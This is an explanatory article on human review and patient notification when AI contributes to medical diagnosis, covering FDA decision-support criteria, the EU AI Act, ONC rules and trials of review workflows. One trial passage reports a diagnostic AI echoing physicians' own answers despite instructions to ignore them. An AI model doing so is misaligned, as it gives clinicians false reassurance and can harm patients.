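# Human review and patient notification when AI contributes to a diagnosis

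## How AI takes part in a diagnosis

Artificial intelligence (AI) takes part in a diagnosis when software that has learned patterns from earlier medical data produces an output that helps determine what is wrong with a patient, how soon the problem is found, or what treatment a doctor recommends. The output can range from a changed place in a queue to a written report. Such software predates today's chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a June brief for the US Congress, dates the first AI-enabled device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised for sale to 1995 and puts the total at about 1,450. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the FDA's list as of its September update, 76% of them in radiology.

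People who worry about errors in diagnostic AI usually ask that a qualified person review its output and that someone tell the patient AI was involved. Both safeguards require knowing where the software affected the patient's care, which is often hard to see, even for staff.

A diagnosis that uses AI involves a vendor, a clinic, a reviewer and a patient. The vendor (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that develops or sells the AI system. The clinic (the "deployer" in EU law) is any hospital, practice or screening programme that uses the system in care. The reviewer is the licensed person who checks an AI output before or after it affects care. This is often a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, but it may also be the family doctor who signs a note. In most cases, the patient does not interact with the software.

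### From symptoms to treatment plan

In this hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, with pain on one side of her chest. The tools used in her care resemble real ones.

While the patient describes her symptoms, a microphone picks up the conversation and an "ambient scribe", a tool built on a large language model, drafts the visit note for the doctor to correct and sign. The patient may not notice the microphone. Jodyn Platt, a health-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, said in an interview republished by NDTV that patients sometimes aren't told about such tools, and that clinics increasingly include consent to them in the general consent to treatment.

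Her vital signs and blood results go into the electronic health record, where another program may turn them into a risk score. In the same interview, David Kao, a cardiologist at the University of Colorado, described algorithms that monitor the record continuously and alert the team when a patient starts to look worse. A nurse or doctor sees the score or warning on a screen, but the patient notices, at most, that a nurse arrives sooner than she expected.

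She then has a chest X-ray. According to the vendor Aidoc (2026), emergency departments typically read scans in order of arrival. Triage software changes that order by analysing each image as it comes in and notifying clinicians when it detects signs of something urgent, such as a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). US regulations (eCFR) bar this software from marking or highlighting a place on the original image and from removing a case from the reading queue. The FDA describes it as giving no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. So the radiologist sees an alert and then opens an unmarked X-ray. The patient sees no sign of the software except, perhaps, a shorter wait. In January 2026, Aidoc announced FDA clearance for a single product that triages fourteen findings on abdominal CT scans.

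If the doctor also orders a chest CT, the software may do more than alert. The eCFR has one category for programs that direct a clinician's attention to part of an image, another for programs that characterise a lesion as suspicious for cancer, and a third for programs that do both. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a vendor's announcement, gives a current example of the combined type, a lung tool that finds nodules between 4 and 30 mm across, describes their texture and edges, and measures their volume. The radiologist sees those findings alongside the scan. The company's second tool measures calcium in the heart's arteries and works on chest scans ordered for other reasons. A woman who came in about her breathing could therefore leave with a warning about heart disease, which would look to her like any other finding in the radiologist's report.

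An emergency doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis might type the patient's history, laboratory values and scan results into an AI system and ask for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. The physician Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, lists this as one of five everyday ways AI enters care. The doctor gets paragraphs of fluent text, often including a treatment plan, while the patient sees only the doctor typing. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that writes such text. Which of these tools need authorisation depends on how the law separates device from non-device software.

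Report drafting goes further, because the radiologist starts from finished sentences. In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to First Read, which drafts the text of a chest X-ray report. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that it covers more than 100 findings. Breakthrough status speeds up FDA review of a product but does not permit its sale. Aidoc's design leaves final approval to the clinician, and a patient would see a radiologist's name on the report. The company lists errors and automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion) among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

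Several programs may have shaped the treatment plan by the time the doctor explains it, and the patient had little chance of noticing any of them except the one that used a microphone.

In autonomous use, unlike the uses above, the software's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. Breast screening is the most likely setting, since most scans are normal. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the vendor Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that may issue reports on normal breast screens in 32 countries with no direct radiologist review. This trade-news account covers what the certificate permits, which may go well beyond what any screening programme does. If a programme did use the software this way, no clinician would see the normal scans, and women would receive their results as usual.

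### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

AI output in any form is sometimes wrong, and vendors describe how often with a few standard terms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Both depend on whether the patient has the condition, which the reviewer does not yet know. When the software flags a patient, the reviewer therefore needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. For a patient without a flag, the matching figure is the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition.

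A real device shows how far apart these can be. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules on radiology products, gives the test results for BriefCase, a triage tool for pneumothorax. On 619 chest X-rays, 139 with a pneumothorax and 480 without, its sensitivity was 94.2% (with a 95% confidence interval from 89.9% to 97.8%) and its specificity 90.8%. In that test set about three flags in four were right. But more than a fifth of the test patients had the condition, which is far more than a busy hospital would see. Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 patients have it, and that the software performs exactly as it did in the test:

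| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 911 | 1,005 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 8,989 | 8,995 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 94 out of 1,005, or about 9%. More than nine flags in ten are false alarms, although the software's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The negative predictive value is above 99.9%, but the software still does not flag six people who have a pneumothorax. Raising the specificity to 98%, the average that Aidoc reports for the newly cleared findings of its abdominal tool, would cut the false alarms in this example from 911 to 198.

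Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. In the table, the software is right for about 91% of patients, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right for 99% and would be useless. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. Plasma cells may be only 1 to 15% of the cells on a slide at first assessment, so a program can score well by classifying the other cells correctly while missing the plasma cells.

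Gitau also questions the "truth" used in these calculations. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells are plasma cells, and a myeloma diagnosis requires at least 10% plasma cells, so a few disputed cells can change the diagnosis. When developers settle these disputes by majority vote, the final labels don't record the disagreement. The sensitivity figure then measures how well the software agrees with a panel of experts, which is useful but weaker than showing how well it detects the disease. The software's uncertainty can also be hidden. In Gitau's example, a model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell, but the screen shows only "plasma cell".

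### How many physicians use AI

The most widely circulated figure comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation. Its press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the AMA surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. It asked which of 17 possible AI uses they had brought into their practice, and 1,342 answered. Of those, 72% reported at least one use, 9% were uncertain which uses their practice offered, and 19% reported none. The AMA combined the first two groups to reach 81%. The 2023 questionnaire had no "uncertain" option, so the fair comparison with that year's 38% is 72%, which is slightly less than double. The list of uses also grew between the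 two surveys, and the AMA did not check the answers against what clinics had installed.

Physicians use AI more for research summaries and documentation than for diagnosis. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports a survey in which the most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%). "Assistive diagnosis" ranked seventh at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. That 17% probably understates how many physicians use AI in ways that can affect a diagnosis, because a research summary can change a prescription and a chart summary can leave out an old illness. The article also covers OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and cites the company's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use it every day. That estimate is hard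 to reconcile with the survey, in which 39% reported using AI research summaries at any frequency.

Surveys of physicians also miss software that hospitals run themselves. Ashoo cites federal data in which 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive AI in their record systems in 2024. A doctor could truthfully answer "none" on the AMA's survey and still work on a ward where a program scores every patient.

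### What counts as an AI contribution

Categories like "assistive diagnosis" classify software by its purpose. Regulators do the same, and each eCFR definition depends on what the vendor intends the device to do. This approach is useful because everyone can agree on the purpose before the software is used with patients. It fails when software built for one job affects another, as when a note-taking tool influences a diagnosis.

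Under a counterfactual test, an AI output contributes to a diagnosis if the diagnosis, its timing or the recommended treatment could have been different without it. The test compares what happened with what the clinic would ordinarily have done for that patient without the output.

The word "could" is necessary because nobody can treat the same patient twice and compare. Staff can usually establish whether the output reached a person or a process while the decision was still open. If it did, it counts as a contribution, even if the result was the same. A stricter test that counted only outputs shown to have changed something would exempt nearly every case in which the reviewer agreed with the software, including those in which the reviewer agreed too easily. The looser test is hard to apply in some cases. It also covers trivial influences as well as grave ones, so it isn't enough to determine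 which contributions call for careful review or for telling the patient.

**An automatic ECG reading.** An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, often comes with a computer's interpretation printed on it. Ashoo points out that doctors have relied on these interpretations for years without telling patients. If a doctor sees the word "normal" before studying the trace, it could have influenced the doctor's own reading, so it meets the test for taking part in the diagnosis, however familiar the machine is. Newer programs learn from data, while older ones apply rules that engineers wrote by hand. The older programs can influence a doctor just as much, and are excluded here only because they are not AI.

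**Triage software can delay unflagged scans.** It leaves every case in the queue, as the eCFR requires, but it can move flagged scans ahead of others. If five flagged scans go ahead of a patient's unflagged one and each takes six minutes, she waits an extra half hour. Based on the figures in the table, most of those flagged scans would be false alarms. The unflagged patient's diagnosis could have come sooner without the software, so the software contributed to her care even though it didn't flag her scan. If the department has a spare radiologist to read flagged scans, she isn't delayed and the software doesn't contribute in this way.

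**A note-taking tool can leave out a symptom.** The woman mentions that she has lost weight, but the AI scribe's draft omits it. Her doctor remembers it and orders the right tests, so today's diagnosis is unaffected. The doctor then signs the note without noticing the omission. Three weeks later a lung specialist reads the note, finds no mention of weight loss, and judges a small nodule less worrying than it is. The AI's omission has now contributed to the specialist's decision. Platt observes that a person still signs the note and answers for it, but the specialist still doesn't know about the weight loss.

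If a program computed a risk score that no one looked at and nothing else depended on, the score did not contribute to the diagnosis. Whether the patient would have fared better if someone had read it is a separate question, which belongs in an inquiry into why the staff missed it. The score did contribute if it affected her care without being seen, for instance by moving her up a nurse's visiting list. The program also contributed if the staff had learned to treat the absence of an alarm as reassurance, because that absence was then an output they were using.

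A doctor who suspects a clot in the lung might privately ask a chatbot, get the same answer and treat for a clot. The chatbot may have influenced the diagnosis even though its answer matched the doctor's suspicion. Doctors seldom ask about what they already consider settled, and without the chatbot this one might have called a colleague or ordered another scan. The answer counts as a contribution if the doctor was still deciding when they asked, but not if they had already ordered the treatment and were only curious. The same test applies whether the doctor typed in the patient's details or asked a general question about chest pain. It can be hard to apply in practice because a private query may leave no trace in the record, and then only the doctor knows that there was an AI output to review or mention.

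## What independent review of AI advice requires

Once staff know that an AI output has been used in a patient's care, someone can review it. "Review" can mean at least three things: checking that the output is plausible, examining its basis, or making a separate diagnosis. Each catches different errors, and a reviewer can do any one without the others.

### Three acts called review

In another version of the case, a program analyses the record of the 61-year-old woman with breathlessness and chest pain. It puts a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at the top of its list of possible diagnoses. One of its inputs is an operation dated two weeks ago, which would make a clot more likely, but the operation took place three years ago and a clerk mistyped the date. The woman also fell against a table yesterday and broke a rib. She told a nurse about the fall, but nobody put it in the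 record.

A doctor who checks for plausibility asks whether the AI's answer fits what they know of the patient. If the AI suggests a clot and the patient has breathlessness and one-sided pain, the doctor accepts the suggestion because a clot can cause both. This check takes seconds and lets the doctor reject an absurd suggestion, but not detect a wrong one that fits the symptoms.

A doctor who examines the basis for the recommendation opens the list of inputs, sees the operation, asks the woman when it was and finds that the recorded date is wrong. The recommendation now has much less support, but the doctor still doesn't know what is wrong with her. If the clerk had typed the right date, the doctor could have found every input correct and the method sound and still have missed the fall, because the inputs didn't include it. Examining the basis doesn't require an opinion on whether the answer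 fits the patient, so a hospital safety officer who has never met her could compare the inputs with the original documents.

To reach their own diagnosis, a doctor questions and examines the woman before opening the program's list. They hear about the fall, press on the sore rib and order an X-ray, and they find the fracture without judging the program's answer or looking at its inputs. If they then open the list, they have to settle the disagreement between its answer and theirs. The program could still be partly right, since a patient with a broken rib can also have a clot. This kind of review takes the most time, and saving that time is often why the clinic bought the software.

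In US law, independent review means that the doctor examines the basis for the software's recommendation and then uses their own judgement to decide. This requires more than checking that the recommendation is plausible, but the doctor does not have to make a diagnosis before seeing the software's.

### The four criteria in US law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains how it interprets that section in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. That guidance replaced a version of 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022, according to the law firm briefing *Automation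 Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026).

Software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four criteria:

1. The vendor does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as the leads of an ECG.
2. The vendor intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and clinical guidelines.
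3. The vendor intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. The vendor intends it to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on any of them when making a decision about an individual patient.

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Images are simpler, because any software that analyses a medical image remains a device. This includes the triage, detection and report-drafting tools that an emergency department might use on the woman's scans. A program that detects an abnormal rhythm in her ECG is a device for a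 similar reason. A radiologist's written report, however, is medical information, so a program that analyses only the report can meet the first two criteria.

Criterion 3 limits the exclusion to software for professionals. A program that gives the same recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. The FDA interprets this criterion to include software that offers options, such as a ranked list of treatments, but not software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

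### What the reviewer must be able to see

Under criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover four matters:

- **Intended use.** The vendor should state what the product is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs.** The vendor should identify the medical information the software needs, and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
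- **Method and validation.** A plain-language description should cover the general approach (a statistical model, say, or an expert panel), the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. A doctor should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients and whether the software performs poorly, or is untested, in some groups.
- **This patient's knowns and unknowns.** The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out problems such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

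For the woman with the broken rib, a screen built this way would show the operation and its date, so a careful doctor could catch the clerk's mistake. The screen would reveal the omission of her fall only if the software checked for an entry about recent injuries and warned that there was none.

The FDA's recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not the vendor keeps its workings secret. To avoid overloading the doctor, the FDA also wants vendors to put the facts most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. Some vendors may need to test with users whether this presentation works. The recommendations aren't binding, and a vendor can meet the statute another way.

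In two of its examples, the FDA classifies similar programs differently because of what the doctor can check. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by matching a patient's diagnosis and demographics to a database of clinical studies, and the other does the same for depression treatments. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, and the studies that most closely match the patient. The depression program is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches, and also leaves out considerations such as warnings from the drug labelling. The FDA doesn't say how often either program ranks the right treatment first.

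A large training set doesn't make up for missing information either. In another example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its labelling describes the purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the decision isn't urgent, but it still fails criterion 4 for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information from the record the software uses. The vendor doesn't provide details, such as the spread of cases across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, that would show whether the results apply to other patients. The screen also doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation for this woman.

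### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails criterion 4 no matter how good its labelling is, because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendation. The agency bases this reasoning on automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments and the FDA expects to increase under time pressure. A program that detects signs of sepsis or stroke in a patient's record and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, even if it uses only ordinary medical information.

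The National Law Review warned that "time-critical" in the 6 January version could cover many health care settings. It also found that the FDA had left in, possibly by oversight, a statement that time-critical software fails criterion 3. In the 29 January version, the FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions and described the change as a minor correction. The result for an urgent tool is the same because it still fails criterion 4. But several of the FDA's examples still cite "Criterion 3 or 4" together, so a vendor can't always tell which feature of the software made it a device.

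The FDA interprets criterion 3 as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive. But if software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, and it meets the other requirements, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This is agency policy, which the FDA could change without any action by Congress. In each row of this table, the FDA starts with a program it would tolerate and changes one or two features to produce a device it would regulate.

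| Software gives | Tolerated | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Care pathway for back pain | Covers chronic low back pain | Covers acute pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Choice of antibiotic | Uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection |
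| Draft summary for a radiology report | Starts from the radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Risk of death around a lung transplant | Estimates risk at 90 days and one year, for planning | Uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate care in hospital |

The radiology row distinguishes between two tools that could produce the same paragraph. One takes a nodule the radiologist has already found and writes a report with a recommended diagnosis, so the radiologist has examined the evidence before reading the report. The other finds the nodule itself, so the radiologist may be checking a statement about a nodule they haven't yet looked for.

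The FDA also tolerates a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values showing just one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The agency gives no numerical threshold for this. The software has to rule out the alternatives before the doctor sees anything. If it wrongly excludes one, the doctor has no list that might prompt a second thought, and can review the basis for the diagnosis shown without ever considering the one left out.

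This partly settles whether an AI system that an emergency doctor might ask for a differential diagnosis is a regulated device. The system can stay outside device regulation if the vendor intends it for unhurried use with text and laboratory values and explains the basis for its output, but it is a device if the vendor intends it for urgent decisions. The vendor of a general chatbot can argue that its product was never a device, even if doctors use it for medical purposes, because the definition of a device also depends on whether the vendor intends a medical purpose.

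### A test for products, with no duty on doctors

Section 520(o)(1)(E) determines whether software is a regulated device, but it does not require clinicians to review the software's recommendations. A doctor who accepts every recommendation within a second does not breach the section, and the software remains outside the device definition as long as the vendor designed it to allow a proper review. Clinicians' duties to exercise judgement come from other sources, such as professional standards and negligence law.

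Software that fails the test can still be sold. A pneumothorax triage tool fails criterion 1, so its vendor follows the device rules, and the FDA reviews performance data for tools of this kind before sale. Exempt software gives the doctor the means to examine its recommendation, but no regulator has to approve it before sale. The vendor makes the initial judgement about whether its own explanations are good enough. The exemption therefore protects patients only if doctors use the information, and the four criteria don't measure whether they do.

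### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on the clinic as well as the vendor. It requires "human oversight" of high-risk AI systems, meaning measures that let people understand, monitor, disregard and stop them. AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs a diagnosis meets this definition.

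Under Article 14, the vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the clinic to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
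- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26(2) requires the clinic to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A clinic could not meet this duty by naming a junior doctor who has had no training on the system and isn't allowed to depart from its results.

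These duties go further than the US test, but they still don't require a person to review every output. Article 14 ties the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, which includes matching a face in a crowd against a database, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. It has no such rule for a diagnosis, so the Act alone doesn't rule out the autonomous reports on normal breast screens that Vara's European certificate is reported to permit. In a screening programme that used them, nobody would perform any of the three acts of review for most women, but the programme would still need people who could monitor the system as a whole, for instance by rereading a sample of its reports, and who could stop it.

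Neither article applies to diagnostic software yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the National Law Review reported as entering into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices.

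The way the AI Act applies to medical devices could change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the medical device regulations, to move devices to a part of the Act's annex where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. If the European Parliament and the Council agree, Articles 14 and 26(2) would no longer bind device vendors and clinics directly. Vendors and clinics would have only the oversight duties that the Commission wrote into the device rules.

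### The US rule on information about predictive tools

For a short time, American hospitals could also get information about the software in their record systems through the certification programme for electronic health records run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals and doctors need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so most have them. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (Legal 500, 2026).

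From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified systems that supplied predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts or readmission risk scores, to offer users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, lists these as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (HIMSS, 2024), users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen itself, by drilling down or through a link. The requirement covered any predictive tool supplied as part of the certified product, even if another company had built it (ONC, *Decision support interventions*). Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

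People often called the result a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (ONC, 2024) encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers.

A year later ONC proposed to drop the requirement. Its HTI-5 proposal of 29 December 2025 would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and cut the model card from another. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole package. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model card. *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (National Law Review) lists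 the requirements that end on 28 December 2026, including the duties to support source attributes, give users access to them, and manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC's main reason was that developers had reported that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. Nonalgorithmic adds two more: that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal nondiscrimination rules. The claim about clinicians is believable, since a doctor on a night shift has little reason to read about a sepsis model's training data, but it comes from the companies that bore the cost of the requirement. It is also weak evidence about the hospital committees that choose software, which some commenters said were the model card's real readers. A committee can read a validation study once and decide whether the tool suits the hospital's patients,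 which benefits every doctor there.

The finding that doctors rarely opened model cards also raises doubts about the FDA's fourth criterion, which depends on doctors using the information they receive. They may not open a vendor's description of its algorithm either. One advantage of Criterion 4 is that the FDA wants facts about the individual patient in the output itself, where the doctor is already looking. A warning that the last potassium result is missing, for example, is more useful at the bedside than a page on how the developers built the model.

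Even with the model card gone, a vendor that wants to keep its software outside device regulation has reason to publish the intended use, inputs, method and validation that the FDA recommends under criterion 4. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that the record of what a vendor promised will exist only where a hospital writes it into a contract. But following the FDA's list is optional, and the list omits who paid for the tool and how the vendor will monitor it after installation. Hospitals that want those facts now have to negotiate for them, which will be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital. *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to this shift of work onto them, and that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule,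 HTI-6.

### When nobody can examine the basis

All these rules assume that a reviewer can learn something useful about where an output came from, which is doubtful for some systems. A neural network that analyses images turns pixels into a score through millions of numerical weights, and a doctor can't read a reason off any of them. Developers can produce a heat map of the areas that influenced the score, but it doesn't show why they did. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons are also model output and may not describe how it reached the answer. If independent review means examining the actual basis for the software's output, nobody, including the vendor, can do it for these systems.

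One reply is that validation data can stand in for reasons. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades because trials showed that it worked, without knowing how. Similarly, a doctor who knows how often a program has been right in similar patients has good reason to give its output some weight. The FDA accepts part of this reply. Under criterion 4, a vendor can describe its general approach as AI, and the results of clinical studies are part of what the doctor reviews. But the mammogram follow-up tool failed this criterion partly because the doctor couldn't see which variables had influenced the recommendation, so the agency also wants some explanation of the individual case.

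The FDA has good reason to want both, because validation data alone do not show whether the output for a particular patient is correct. In the earlier example of the pneumothorax tool, about 9% of flags were right. A radiologist can use that figure to judge how seriously to take flags in general, but not whether this patient's flag is a false alarm. If a doctor knows only the error rate and it is low, the sensible course is to follow the software nearly every time, which is the primary reliance that criterion 4 is meant to prevent.

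Although an image network's calculation is hidden, a radiologist can review its diagnosis because a trained person can see the evidence, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, in the same X-ray. The radiologist makes their own diagnosis and, if it differs from the network's, uses validation data to help decide how carefully to re-examine the image. If a program instead estimated a patient's risk of heart disease from a photograph of the retina, using features that no doctor can see, looking at the photograph again would not help a doctor check the estimate. The doctor could test it against other evidence, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, or trust the validation study.

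Measured error rates are less useful for reviewing advice from a general language model than from a tool with one narrow task. A vendor can measure how often a triage tool detects a pneumothorax, and the figure applies as long as the patients and the software stay much the same. Doctors ask a language model about any condition, in their own words, and the vendor may change the model from one month to the next. A study of its accuracy covers only the questions and version tested, so an emergency doctor who asks about an unusual combination of symptoms will often have no error rate for that question. The doctor can still check the facts in the answer against the patient's record and read any guidelines or studies it cites. These checks can expose a false argument even if the doctor doesn't know how the model reached its answer. They won't reveal a symptom that the doctor forgot to enter, which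 is one reason to form a diagnosis before asking.

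## Where human review sits in the workflow

A doctor who forms a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer can compare the two. Many products show the software's answer first, and in a few uses no doctor sees the case at all. When a clinic chooses a workflow, it decides whether the doctor or the software assesses the case first, which cases a person reviews, and what happens when that person disagrees with the software.

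| Design | Who acts first | Cases a person reviews | On disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown during the reading or visit | Clinician and AI together | All | Clinician decides |
| Clinician first, AI second | Clinician | All | Clinician keeps or changes their answer |
| AI first, clinician second | AI | All | Clinician decides, having already seen the AI's answer |
| AI sorts cases into one or two readings | AI | All, some of them twice | Readers decide, or refer the case to a meeting |
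| AI interrupts when it detects a likely error | Clinician | All, with a second look at flagged cases | Clinician accepts or rejects the alert |
| Clinician signs off an AI consultation later | AI | All, from a written record | Clinician edits the draft or contacts the patient |
| Autonomous use | AI | None, or only those the software refers | Nobody is there to disagree at the time |

Clinics can combine these designs. In a Swedish breast screening trial, for example, software determined how many radiologists read each scan and also showed them its findings as they read.

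### Doctor first or AI first

When AI suggestions appear during a consultation, the doctor can follow them up while the patient is still there to answer questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised test of this design in 260 simulated visits. After statistical adjustment, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of visits without the AI and 74.6% with it. That is about one more correct list for every eight visits, although the confidence interval runs from about one in every four to one in every 37. The drawback is that the doctor never records an opinion formed without the software, so if the final diagnosis is wrong, nobody can tell whether the doctor would have got it right alone.

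In a clinician-first design, the doctor commits to an answer, then opens the AI's analysis and decides whether to change anything. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this with the reverse order. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases based on real patients and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions for diagnosis. One group of 27 pasted each case into the AI and read its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted in the case and their answers. In both groups, the AI could show where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and critique each diagnosis, and the doctor made the final decision.

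Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they saw it second and 75% with ordinary resources alone. The gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group of physicians who used it (the abstract's figure of 90% appears to be the median).

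Everett and colleagues could see what the AI changed because the clinician-first group had recorded their answers before seeing the AI's. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. A clinic that shows the AI's answer first can't count how often the AI made a doctor's decision worse.

The order also affected the AI's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answers, even though it was instructed to disregard them. When the AI repeats the doctor's answers, it gives the doctor false reassurance. A vendor can avoid the problem by running the software before the doctor enters an answer and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer.

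Evidence also suggests that doctors rely more on an answer they see first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article from Columbia DBMI, describes a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested an AI tool for skin conditions on nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement deferred to it more. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The article doesn't give the size of this effect, and it reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, so it supports little beyond the direction of the effect.

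These results conflict less than they seem to. In the Everett trial the AI scored higher than unaided doctors, so a doctor who followed it closely would usually score higher too. But following it closely harms the minority of patients for whom the AI is wrong, and an average score hides that harm. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that physicians who used an AI agent while reasoning did about as well as five junior specialists who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice test more directly which order is safer.

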